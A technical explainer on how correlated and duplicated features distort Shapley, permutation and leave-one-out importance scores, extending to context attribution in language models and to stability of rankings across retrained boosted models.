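from the marginal score of x1 to that of x2. When the two inputs have equal positive values and are positively correlated, credit therefore moves from the feature with the larger weight to the one with the smaller weight. Chen and colleagues simulated the model x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 with all three inputs equal to 1. The marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3 at any correlation. If only x2 and x3 are correlated, at 0.8, the conditional scores are 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

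### Copies dilute credit and reverse rankings

Under the conditional version, adding an exact copy of a feature can reverse the order of importance. Suppose feature B raises a prediction by 3 and an independent feature A raises it by 2, with no interaction, so B ranks first. Now suppose the data also includes C, an exact copy of B. Knowing either B or C determines the other, so whichever comes first in an ordering gets the full 3 and the other gets 0. Each comes before the other in half of the orderings, so both score 1.5 and rank below A, which still scores 2.

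With k copies, each scores 3/k, so ten copies score 0.3 each. A ridge penalty also spreads weight across copies, but it does so by changing the trained model. Conditional Shapley values dilute the credit even if the model uses B alone and ignores every copy. In that case, retraining cannot remove the dilution, but defining the score differently can.

The copies' scores add up to the original 3 here only because the model is additive. Kumar and colleagues derive general formulas for adding an exact copy, under which the total can change when features interact. Suppose the model is 6·A·B, where A and B are independent with mean 0, and both equal 1 in the row being explained. The expected output stays at 0 when only one of them is known and rises to 6 when both are.

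| Features in the explanation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 3 | – |
| A, B and C, a copy of B | 4 | 1 | 1 |

A now completes the pair whenever it comes after at least one copy, which happens in two-thirds of the orders. The copies together get 2, less than B got alone, even though no prediction has changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that this could affect a fairness audit. If B is a sensitive attribute and C is a non-sensitive feature that matches it perfectly, the audit's results depend on whether the analyst includes C in the explanation.

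### When copies share credit and when only one gets it

Shapley values can split credit among copies of a feature or give it only to the copy the model uses, depending on the value function and the model's weights. Descriptions that state either result can therefore be right. In the earlier additive example, suppose B and C have mean 0 and equal 1 in the row being explained.

| Weights on B and C | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
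|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Exact copies always share credit equally under the conditional version. Under the marginal version, they share it equally only if the model splits its weight equally between them, and a copy that the model ignores gets nothing. Two scores of 1.5 therefore don't show whether the model uses both copies. Near-copies get unequal conditional scores, such as the 0.6 and 0.4 above.

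In a simulated drug-response study, Chen and colleagues spread credit among correlated genes in two ways. The first was to compute conditional Shapley values for a lasso model after training. The second was to train an elastic net instead, whose marginal Shapley values also spread the credit.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) suggests marginal Shapley values for sparse models and conditional ones for models with highly correlated inputs. A lasso trained on highly correlated genes fits both descriptions, so the rule gives no clear answer. The choice matters most for such a model, because marginal and conditional values agree when duplicate features already have equal weights.

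For tree ensembles, how credit is divided may also depend on the software. Kumar and colleagues class the original TreeSHAP algorithm as conditional, but note that it cannot credit a feature that no tree uses. In an experiment in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020), TreeSHAP's scores roughly followed the marginal ones but were larger for the most predictive feature. Frye and colleagues explain that trees tend to split on predictive features first and that TreeSHAP favours features used in early splits. Janzing and colleagues report that the SHAP package's explainer for trees later switched to the marginal version.

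### Redundancy as a joint effect

The functional ANOVA decomposition also helps explain why correlated features share conditional credit. It writes a model as a sum of parts, one for each set of features. The part for a set is whatever knowing that set adds beyond the parts for its smaller subsets. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) uses the fact that if each part is divided equally among the features in its set, a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its shares.

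For f = x1 with correlation r between x1 and x2, the part for x1 alone is x1 and the part for x2 alone is r·x2. Their sum includes the shared information twice, so the joint part must be −r·x2. Each feature gets half of the joint part, which again gives x1 − r·x2/2 for x1 and r·x2/2 for x2.

Enouen and Liu classify a joint part by its covariance with the model's output. A positive covariance means synergy, where features provide more together than separately, and a negative one means redundancy. The covariance is −r² here, but +1 for the model x1·x2 with independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1.

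A Shapley value combines the effects of redundancy and interaction in one number, so an analyst can't tell them apart from the scores alone. Suppose both inputs equal 1. If they are exact copies and the model is x1, the conditional scores are 0.5 each. If they are independent and the model is x1·x2, the scores are the same. The analyst could do without either one of the features in the first case, but the model needs both in the second.

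Enouen and Liu propose training a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, and checking whether it matches the original model's accuracy. If it does, they argue, SHAP explanations can generally be trusted on that data set. In their main example of redundancy, models predict which of seven tree types covers a plot of land. Altitude and soil type are the most important features, and they overlap because some soils occur only at certain altitudes. A neural network reached 80.4% accuracy, the additive model 72.4%, and an additive model with some joint terms 82.2%.

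This check can detect synergy but may miss redundancy. An additive model fits f = x1 perfectly at any correlation, yet the conditional scores credit x2. Enouen and Liu's theorem also implies this, because it shows that additive models can represent functions whose decomposition contains joint parts once features are correlated. Correlation between altitude and soil therefore can't by itself explain the eight-point gap in accuracy, so some features probably also have a real joint effect on the tree type.

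### The argument for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version with a causal argument. They hold that an explanation should describe how a model's inputs produce its output, and they distinguish those inputs from the real features of a person or object. In a loan application, a clerk can change the income on the form without changing the debts listed there, even if income and debt are related in the population. Setting some inputs therefore leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, and the marginal version fills them in from that distribution.

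On this view, giving credit to an unused feature is a mistake. Their example has f = x1, where x1 and x2 are always equal and take the values 0 and 1 equally often. The conditional score of x2 is x1/2 − 1/4, which is 0.25 when both features are 1 and −0.25 when both are 0, even though changing the x2 input would never change the output. They reject attempts to "improve" Kernel SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately, because they think the marginal approximation was already the right quantity.

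The argument follows if its premise about inputs is right, but it leaves out causal relations between the real-world features, which may matter to the person receiving the explanation. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also uses interventions, but on the real-world features instead of the model's inputs. For f = x1, when the features have correlation r, the attributions then depend on how the correlation arises.

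| Source of the correlation | Average x1 after setting x2 | Scores of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x2 causes x1 | r·x2 | x1 − r·x2/2, r·x2/2 |
| x1 causes x2 | 0 | x1, 0 |
| A third variable causes both | 0 | x1, 0 |

The causal scores match the conditional ones in the first row and the marginal ones in the other two. Suppose a model predicts illness from blood pressure alone, and salt intake affects blood pressure. Changing the model's salt input doesn't change its prediction, but a patient who eats less salt may lower it. Enouen and Liu describe this as the difference between "engineer-level" and "scientist-level" causality. Neither standard value function reliably measures the effect of actually eating less salt, and the data alone usually can't establish which row applies.

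### The argument for conditional values

Aas and colleagues start from a different premise, that v(S) should be the best estimate of the prediction given only the features in S. Under squared error, the conditional average is that estimate. They also assume that a model's outputs can be spurious far from its training data, where the marginal version often evaluates it.

Aas and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' account histories, including the highest and lowest checking balances. The marginal version can combine one customer's highest balance with another's lowest, so that the lowest is above the highest. When they fixed the highest balance and sampled other account features, Kernel SHAP produced combinations far outside the range of the training data, while their method did not. For one customer, the two methods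 gave the variability of the credit-account balance scores of opposite sign.

In their simulations with ten skewed and correlated features, the average error was 1.182 for Kernel SHAP, 1.181 for TreeSHAP and 0.199 for the best of their own methods. In an earlier version of the paper, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) found that all their methods outperformed Kernel SHAP in a three-feature experiment with a linear model once the correlation exceeded 0.05. These results measure how well each method estimates the conditional values, which Aas and colleagues take as the true ones. They are strong evidence about estimation but can't show that the conditional definition is better, since even exact marginal scores would count as errors.

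Frye and colleagues add that models which behave identically on real data, as the thermometer models do, always get the same conditional scores but can get different marginal ones.

Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. After they trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex, the network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. The overall marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores remained similar. An auditor using marginal scores could therefore conclude that the model had stopped treating men and women differently, even though its decisions had barely changed. Kumar and colleagues cite a related attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP uses.

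A nonzero conditional score for sex shows that sex carries information about the model's output, but it doesn't prove that the model relies on sex. In the model f = x1 with r = 0.8, the second feature scores 0.4 when both inputs equal 1, whether x1 is a deliberate proxy for it or a legitimate measurement that correlates with it. Comparing the model's average predictions for men and women would reveal the association more directly, and Chen and colleagues also note that correlation analysis can identify proxies.

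### How much unrealistic inputs matter

A linear model doesn't produce erratic outputs on unrealistic inputs, but redundancy can still make its weights arbitrary, and therefore its marginal scores too. Neural networks and other flexible models can behave irregularly as well as arbitrarily away from the data.

Frye and colleagues tested this with a tree-based outlier detector. They generated data sets of 10,000 rows with 20 features, each a noisy reading of one hidden value that was either 0 or 1. To create outliers, they made the first five features reflect the opposite value in 1% of the rows. The detector found every outlier. They counted an explanation as correct only if those five features had the five largest scores.

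About a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level, and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations were wrong much less often at almost all levels. The marginal version fills in about half of the missing features' values from rows with the opposite hidden value, which makes ordinary rows look like outliers. Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution that generated the data, but an analyst working with real data would have to estimate it, which adds error.

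Unrealistic inputs can also distort global scores. Frye and colleagues average the local scores for the correct class, so each feature's global score represents part of the model's accuracy. In a classifier that estimates the age of abalone, a type of shellfish, from four weights and three lengths, the marginal version gave one feature a large negative score. Taken literally, this means the feature makes the model less accurate. The conditional version gave no feature a large negative score. The difference came from combinations of measurements that rarely or never occur together.

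The conditional version is also clearer to interpret when the model is very accurate. If the model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, v(S) is the true probability of the outcome given the features in S. Frye and colleagues checked this by predicting LSD use from ten yes-or-no features about other drugs. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. These values agreed with the conditional scores of a single forest trained on all ten features.

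### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues accept parts of both arguments and think the choice should depend on the purpose. They consider the marginal version best for most applications in explainable AI. For biological discovery, they reject Sundararajan and Najmi's Dummy axiom, because many different models may represent the same biological process equally well. A researcher choosing genes to test in the laboratory needs to know about every informative gene, including those a particular lasso model happened to leave out.

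Choosing between marginal and conditional Shapley values by purpose resolves much of the dispute, but both still have practical weaknesses. Marginal scores depend on how the model behaves where data are sparse, and conditional scores depend on which redundant copies of a feature the analyst includes. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* keeps the distinction between being true to the model and being true to the data, and compares both versions on prediction tasks from the US census.

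### Objections to both versions

Kumar and colleagues see the choice between the conditional and marginal versions as a dilemma, and doubt that either is a suitable general measure of feature importance. The conditional version requires a separate distribution for each subset of features, or about 268 million distributions for the 28 features in the mortgage example. The marginal version relies on the model's outputs for inputs absent from its training data.

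Some of their objections apply even without correlation. If a model multiplies independent features with mean 0, every feature gets the same score, even if one has a far larger value than the others. Shapley values can also be a poor guide to action. For the one-feature model 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1, the score at x = 1 is 2. The output is already at its maximum there, but a user might take the high positive score as a reason to increase x, which would lower the output.

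A separate line of criticism uses logical rules to define relevance. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the prediction and has no unnecessary conditions. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that, under this definition, an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one by Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this can happen with any number of variables in Boolean functions, whose output is true or false.

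Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two independent fair coins shows heads, and the first shows heads and the second tails. The first coin alone guarantees the output, so the second is irrelevant in the sense that it isn't needed for that guarantee. Their Shapley values are 0.375 and −0.125, and the marginal and conditional versions agree because the coins are independent. The negative score is defensible as a measure of evidence, because learning only that the second coin shows tails lowers the chance of an output of 1 from 75% to 50%. But it would mislead someone who wants to know which coins were needed for this result, and removing correlations from the data would not help because the coins are already independent.

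## How removal and permutation scores behave when features overlap

Removal and permutation methods score a feature by the accuracy lost without it. There are three common versions:

- Leave-one-out with retraining (LOCO): train a new model without feature j and record how much higher its error on fresh data is.
- Removal without retraining: keep the trained model, replace feature j with a fixed value such as its average, and record the rise in error.
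- Permutation: keep the trained model, shuffle feature j, and record the rise in error, usually averaged over several shuffles.

Suppose the thermometer readings have mean 0 and variance 1, and we measure accuracy by squared error. Replacing a reading with the average changes the prediction by the weight w times the reading, so the error rises by w². Shuffling replaces the reading with one from another day. The difference between readings from two independent days has variance 2, so the error rises by 2w². Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove this shuffling formula for linear models fitted by least squares, however strongly the features are correlated, in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, the first version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*.

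| Weights (w1, w2) | Leave-one-out with retraining | Replaced by average | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (3, −2) | 0, 0 | 9, 4 | 18, 8 |

### Masking

With retraining, each thermometer scores zero, because the new model predicts just as well from the other one. Removing both raises the error from 0 to 1, the full variance of the temperature. This effect is called masking, where each feature scores near zero because the others carry the same information. The zeros correctly indicate that either thermometer can be dropped on its own, but they mislead an analyst who takes them to mean that both can be dropped, or that temperature is irrelevant.

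Near-copies mask each other's importance almost as strongly as exact copies do. Suppose x1 and x2 are standardized features with correlation r, and the target equals x1. Without x1, the best linear prediction is r·x2, and its squared error is 1 − r². Removing the only feature that determines the target therefore raises the error by 0.19 when r is 0.9, and by 0.02 when r is 0.99. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) gives the general formula for a linear model, in which a feature's leave-one-out score is its squared weight times the part of its variance that the other features can't predict.

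Leave-one-out scores also may not add up to the accuracy they are meant to explain. In the chain example from Zheng and Raskutti, the three features together reduce squared error by 3, but their leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 1, which leaves two-thirds of the explained variance unattributed. The Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, which add up to 3.

### Permutation scores shrink with the square of the weight

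Permutation scores dilute the credit for exact copies of a feature faster than Shapley values do, though a copy scores zero only if the model ignores it. If k copies share the weight equally, each has weight 1/k and scores 2/k², so their total is 2/k, which shrinks as k grows. Shapley values computed from the same reduction in error give each copy 1/k, so their total is always 1.

| Copies | Permutation score of each | Sum of permutation scores | Shapley value of each |
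|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

This can make permutation scores reverse a ranking that Shapley values preserve. If the target also includes 0.2 times an independent feature of variance 1, that feature's permutation score is 0.08, four times the score of each of the ten copies. Its Shapley value is 0.04, less than half of each copy's.

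Unequal weights can have the opposite effect. The model (3, −2) gives permutation scores of 18 and 8, a total of 26, although a thermometer would score only 2 if the model used it alone. Permutation scores therefore depend heavily on how training split the weight. Shuffling both readings together, so that they still agree, gives a score of 2 for every perfect model.

Wang, Mao and colleagues, in *A Model Explanation Framework Aligning Shapley Contributions and Permutation Feature Importance*, nevertheless recommend the permutation ranking as the ground truth for checking SHAP scores. They predict which of 1,470 employees will leave a company. Job level and monthly income have a correlation of 0.95, and neither appears in the permutation top ten, while marginal SHAP ranks monthly income first. The employee number, apparently just an identifier, comes tenth by permutation. Wang and colleagues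 didn't shuffle job level and income together, so overlap is only a likely explanation for why both are missing from the top ten. Still, permutation is a poor ground truth because it can rank two features low just because they overlap.

### Random forests

Breiman introduced permutation importance for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. In 2011, Toloşi and Lengauer observed that correlation can leave an informative feature with a score no higher than that of a less informative feature, and that the scores depend on the size of the correlated group.

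Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, derived both effects mathematically. They consider p normally distributed features of variance 1, where each pair has correlation c and each feature has covariance τ with the target. The permutation score of each feature is then

2·(τ/(1 − c + p·c))²

As c approaches 1, this approaches 2τ²/p², so the score falls with the square of p, as it did for the thermometers. With τ = 0.7 and c = 0.5, the score is 0.98 for a feature on its own, 0.44 in a pair and 0.03 in a group of ten. The formula is for the best possible prediction function, but in simulations the average scores from forests of 1,000 trees followed it closely.

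In one example, two features have covariance 0.7 with the target and correlation 0.9 with each other, and four independent features have covariance 0.6 with the target. The formula gives each of the two more informative features a score of 0.27 and each of the other four a score of 0.72. If the analyst removes one of the pair and retrains, the remaining one scores 0.98 and ranks first.

Negative correlation raises the scores. With τ = 0.2, each of two features scores 0.08 if they are uncorrelated and 8 if their correlation is −0.9. In the second case the features largely cancel, so their sum varies little and the model gives it a large weight. Shuffling one feature stops them from cancelling, which changes the prediction a lot.

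Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that permutation importance overrates correlated features. They simulated a target from twelve features of variance 1:

| Features | Correlation with each other | Weights in the target |
|---|---|---|
| X1 to X4 | 0.9 | 5, 5, 2, 0 |
| X5 to X8 | 0 | −5, −5, −2, 0 |
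| X9 to X12 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The scores of the correlated features were far too high relative to their weights. The excess was largest when the algorithm could choose from only a few randomly selected features at each split, because a correlated feature was then often available without the ones it overlaps with.

Gregorutti and colleagues fix each feature's covariance with the target, so a higher correlation between features means that they share more information and each needs less weight, whereas Strobl and colleagues fix the weights, so a higher correlation makes each feature more informative by itself. In Strobl's simulation, X4 has a weight of zero but a covariance with the target of 0.9·(5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8, while X5 has a weight of −5 and a covariance of only −5. The tree-building algorithm evaluates one feature at a time, given the splits already made, so it often chooses X4 for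 an early split. The forest then depends on X4, and shuffling X4 makes its predictions worse.

Strobl and colleagues also blame the shuffling itself, because it breaks the feature's link with the other features as well as with the target. Shuffling can't cause the problem unless the trained model uses the feature, since X4 would have a permutation score of zero in a linear model that gave it no weight, however strongly it was correlated with the other features.

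Whether the extra credit is an error depends on what the analyst wants to know. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues, 2010) confirmed that correlated features get a larger share of the importance when they are associated with the outcome, but found no bias when no feature is associated with it. The paper notes that the extra credit may be useful in genetics, where correlated markers can help locate the variant that matters. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases*, a letter about random-forest terminology, similarly calls high scores for features with no effect of their own "not outright wrong", but adds that such scores may surprise people used to regression coefficients.

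### Inputs the model never saw

Shuffling one of two correlated features creates rows that could not occur in the data. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model whose features include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women, so the importance score depends on the model's predictions for these impossible rows. Marginal Shapley values also depend on predictions for such rows.

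Hooker and Mentch tested how correlation affects permutation scores, using simulated data with ten features and 2,000 rows. Five of the features, x1 to x5, each had a weight of 1. When all the features were independent, the scores put them in the correct order for random forests, neural networks and linear models. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, the order stayed correct for linear models, but for forests and neural networks both features ranked above x3, x4 and x5, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

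A smaller simulation shows why the forests went wrong. The target was x1 plus noise, and x2 had a correlation of 0.9 with x1 but no effect. Nearly all the data lay along the diagonal where x1 and x2 are similar. A tree predicts the average of the training rows that fall in the same region as the input, and in an empty corner those rows have to come from one end of the diagonal or the other. The value of x1 determines which end in some trees, and x2 determines it in others. The forest averages these trees, so its prediction in that corner depends on both features, and x2 gets credit. Neural networks had a different problem, which was that their predictions varied much more from one trained network to another away from the data.

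In these simulations the permutation scores correctly describe the trained models, which do respond to x2. But the models learned this response in regions where they had no data, and no accuracy test on real data would detect it. Permutation also credited two irrelevant near-copies in the linear model that Ewald and colleagues simulated. Hooker and Mentch therefore understate the risk from near-copies when they argue that permutation misleads only if features are correlated and the model is flexible.

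The choice of method can change which features an analyst keeps. Hooker and Mentch used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low when they retrained the forest after shuffling. An analyst who kept only the top features by permutation might have chosen temperature over year, which could have hurt later analysis. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues regard extrapolation as a flaw in every method that shuffles without restriction, and they propose three alternatives that reduce or eliminate it.

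### Shuffling within similar rows

Conditional permutation avoids most unrealistic rows by shuffling a feature only among rows where the other features have similar values. The version by Strobl and colleagues works as follows for each tree in a forest:

1. Measure the tree's accuracy on rows that it was not trained on.
2. Choose the features to hold fixed, such as those with a correlation of at least 0.2 with the feature of interest. Use the values at which the tree splits these features to divide the data into a grid.
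3. Shuffle the feature of interest within each cell of the grid.
4. Measure the accuracy again and record the drop.

The feature's score is the average drop over all the trees. In the twelve-feature simulation, X1 and X2 now scored about the same as X5 and X6, whose weights are equally large, and the scores of X3 and X4 fell. The correlated features with small or zero weights remained somewhat overrated. In a study of 310 amino-acid sequences with 104 features, a polarity measure that had ranked below two features correlated with influential ones rose from 11th to 7th place.

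Conditional permutation scores depend on how features overlap as well as on their weights, although these results make the scores look like a way to recover the weights. For linear models, Hooker and Mentch show that a feature's conditional score is 2w² times the variance it still has once the others are known, where w is its weight. This remaining variance is only 0.13 for X1 in the twelve-feature simulation, so exact conditioning in a linear model would give X1 about an eighth of the score of X5, even though their weights are equally large. The near-equal scores in the forest suggest that the grid was too coarse to hold the other features fixed, and that this partly offset the masking.

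Du and colleagues prove that under squared error, the ideal conditional permutation score is twice the ideal score from leave-one-out with retraining. Both scores measure how much a feature improves the accuracy of the best possible model when all the other features are available. If two thermometers always agree, shuffling one's readings among days when the other shows the same temperature changes nothing, so both thermometers score zero. Conditional permutation thus avoids the extrapolation problem but introduces masking. It also requires an estimate of how each feature depends on the others, although it does not require retraining.

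### Leave-one-out compared with Shapley values

Verdinelli and Wasserman compare leave-one-out with Shapley values that divide up the reduction in squared error. Such a Shapley value is a weighted average of leave-one-out scores, computed over every possible set of other features. It stays above zero for exact copies because some of those sets don't contain another copy. In their main example, the target is β·X1 plus γ times each of the other d − 1 features, plus noise, and every feature has variance 1. The scores of X1 are:

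| Weight on X1 | Weight on each other feature | Features | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0 | Independent | β² | β² |
| β | 0 | Exact copies | 0 | β²/d |
| 0 | γ | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | γ | Exact copies | 0 | γ²·(d − 1)²/d |

The last entry follows from the paper's definition, although the paper prints γ²·d². With 100 copies and β = 1, the Shapley value in the second row is 0.01, which might also lead an analyst to dismiss the feature. In the last row, X1 gets a large Shapley value even though the target formula doesn't include it.

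Some statisticians recommend Shapley values for correlated data because they give two equally predictive copies the same positive score, whereas leave-one-out gives both zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that this happens but doubt that it solves the problem. They conclude that Shapley values take much more computation and offer little beyond leave-one-out. That conclusion assumes that the squared weight is the right measure of importance, which they acknowledge is debatable. Giving X1 credit in the last row is reasonable for someone who wants to know which measurements contain information about the outcome.

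Their preferred score divides the leave-one-out score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In a linear model, this recovers the feature's squared weight. If the target is x1, and x1 has a correlation of 0.9 with x2, the score of x1 is 0.19/0.19 = 1. For exact copies, the score is 0/0, and they think it makes sense to say that the data can't determine the feature's importance.

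They also consider the score that leave-one-out would give if the feature were independent of the others. This removes the effect of correlation but brings back extrapolation, because it requires predictions for combinations of feature values with little or no data. They call this trade-off a "Faustian bargain". In one simulation, the target was 5·W plus noise, and another feature was 3·W² plus noise. This score came out much too low for W because most of the required combinations never occurred.

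### Facts stated twice in a prompt

Masking also affects attempts to find out which parts of a prompt led a language model to its answer. A common method deletes one passage at a time and records how much the log-probability of the original answer falls. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) writes the score of passage i as

s_i = log p(answer | full prompt) − log p(answer | prompt without passage i)

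When passages repeat the same text, removing one from a language model's input behaves more like leave-one-out with retraining, even though the model isn't retrained. The model can usually still answer from the remaining passages.

Suppose two sentences in a prompt each state that a meeting is on Tuesday. The model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.98 with both sentences, 0.97 with either one alone and 0.14 with neither. Deleting one sentence gives a score of ln(0.98/0.97) = 0.01, while deleting both gives ln(0.98/0.14) = 1.95. The Shapley value of each sentence is 0.97.

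*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured this effect in long documents containing text and images. The experiment first hid one region that contained the relevant fact, then every known place where the fact appeared. On 81 inputs, 40–55% of the originally correct answers stayed correct after the first step but not after the second. A test that hides a single region would miss the dependence on the fact in these cases. The true share may be higher, because in some documents the answer was still visible in a figure or logo after the second step. The result concerns single-region tests and doesn't establish how often deployed attribution systems fail.

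Duplicate evidence is also common in practice. For half of the questions whose answer appeared on more than one page, a standard keyword search returned both the annotated page and a copy in its top five results. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) added near-duplicate passages to prompts and also found that methods failed when they scored each passage separately. It used models with public weights because commercial services often don't provide the probabilities these scores require.

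Removal scores can also understate the contributions of language-model agents that work together. If each agent has an identical clone, removing any one of them changes little, because the clone can do its work. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which three roles had reference scores of 3, 11 and 0, but leave-one-out scores of 0, 8 and 0.

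Computing the scores more efficiently doesn't help. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the leave-one-out scores of all tokens in a prompt without running the model once per token, under an assumption about the model's stability. For the Tuesday prompt, a perfect estimate would still be 0.01 for each sentence, because the problem lies in how the score is defined.

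Deleting several passages at once can reveal repeated evidence. ContextCite deletes random parts of the prompt many times and fits a sparse linear model to the results. If each run keeps each sentence with probability one half, an ordinary linear fit gives each Tuesday sentence a score of 0.97, the same as its Shapley value. But each copy's score falls quickly as the number of copies grows, because the answer changes only when all of them are missing. With ten copies, each sufficient for the answer, each would get about 0.004, compared with a Shapley value of 0.19.

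A language model may also have memorized the fact during training, and deleting text from the prompt can't remove that memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletion scores can distinguish claims based on the supplied passages from those based on the model's memory, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across six models, deleting one passage at a time scored 0.54–0.67, and deleting all of them scored 0.62–0.75. ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model tested, which is indistinguishable from chance. The paper suggests that redundancy is the reason, since the model can produce the same answer from another passage or from memory.

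## How retraining moves credit between correlated features

Most of the scores discussed so far describe one trained model. Retraining it with a different random seed can shift weight between correlated features, which changes their attribution scores.

The Rashomon set gives a way to measure how far they can change. It contains every model of a given type whose error is within a chosen tolerance ε of the smallest possible error. Suppose the target is 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 plus noise, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. Among linear models whose expected squared error is within ε of the minimum, the weight on x1 can be anywhere within √(ε/(1 − r²)) of 0.5. This weight is also the marginal Shapley value of x1 in a row where x1 equals 1. For ε = 0.01, the ranges are:

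| Correlation | Lowest score of x1 | Highest score of x1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | −0.21 | 1.21 |

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed reporting a range of this kind in *All Models Are Wrong, but Many Are Useful* (2019). Their measure, model class reliance, gives the smallest and largest permutation importance a feature has across the models in the Rashomon set. However, the extremes may come from models that training would never produce. For example, ridge regression with plenty of data would give each of the two earlier features a weight near 0.5.

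Stability describes the models that training actually produces. A feature ranking is stable if its order stays much the same after retraining. Researchers measure this with the rank correlation between two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical, or with the flip rate, which is how often retraining reverses the order of two particular features. A flip rate of 50% means their order is no more repeatable than chance.

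### How boosting can favour one feature

Gradient boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, added one at a time. Each new tree predicts the residual, which is the part of the target that the earlier trees have not explained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that this process concentrates credit on whichever correlated feature the model happens to use first:

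1. The first tree finds x1 and x2 almost equally useful. A small difference in the training sample decides between them, say in favour of x1.
2. The model adds a fraction of this tree's prediction, which removes part of the shared signal from the residual.
3. Both features are now less useful, but x1 keeps a slight advantage, so later trees tend to choose it again.
4. Over hundreds of trees this advantage builds up, and x1 gets most of the credit. With another random seed, x2 might have come first.

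The third step of the argument is the weakest. The paper supports it with an example in which the target is x1 plus noise, and the model repeatedly adds a fraction h of the best linear fit on a single feature. If the model selects x1 first, the residual is (1 − h)·x1 plus noise. x1 can then explain an amount (1 − h)² of the residual's variance, while x2 can explain only r²·(1 − h)², so the model selects x1 again. But the target does not include x2, so preferring x1 is correct rather than arbitrary.

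If the target is the average of x1 and x2 and the first step uses x1, the second step favours x2. With r = 0.9 and h = 0.1, the residual's covariance is 0.855 with x1 and 0.865 with x2. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that linear boosting then alternates between the two features and doesn't concentrate credit on either. They attribute the concentration in real boosted trees instead to threshold splits, trees with several levels, and random limits on which features each tree can use. Their experiments measure only the combined effect of these three factors.

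Longer sequences of trees concentrated credit more. In a group of five equally important features with correlation 0.9, the top feature's share of credit rose steadily as a single model gained trees. The share stayed flat when the same number of trees was divided among independently trained models and the scores were averaged. The second result is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism than the first, because averaging cancels arbitrary choices whatever caused them.

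### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose a method called DASH, short for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP:

1. Train 200 boosted models with randomly chosen settings, letting each tree use only 10–50% of the features.
2. Keep the models whose validation error is close to the best.
3. Select up to 30 that differ as much as possible in which features they use.
4. Compute marginal Shapley values for each selected model and average them.
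5. Report how much each feature's scores vary across the models, relative to its average importance.

One experiment compared DASH with three alternatives on 5,000 simulated rows and 50 features, arranged in ten correlated groups of five. The target was a weighted sum of the group averages, with weights from 2 down to 0, plus noise. Each of the 50 repetitions used new data, and stability was the average rank correlation between repetitions.

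| Explained model | Stability at r = 0 | At r = 0.9 | At r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.927 |
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| Average of 30 models that differ only in random seed | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.977 |

Averaging keeps the ranking stable as correlation grows, while rankings from single models become less stable. Seed averaging, the simplest kind, does as well as DASH in this experiment, so DASH's elaborate selection of models adds nothing to stability. The selection helped more when the target contained squares and interactions. With that target and a correlation of 0.9, stability was 0.811 for the best single model, 0.857 for seed averaging and 0.887 for DASH.

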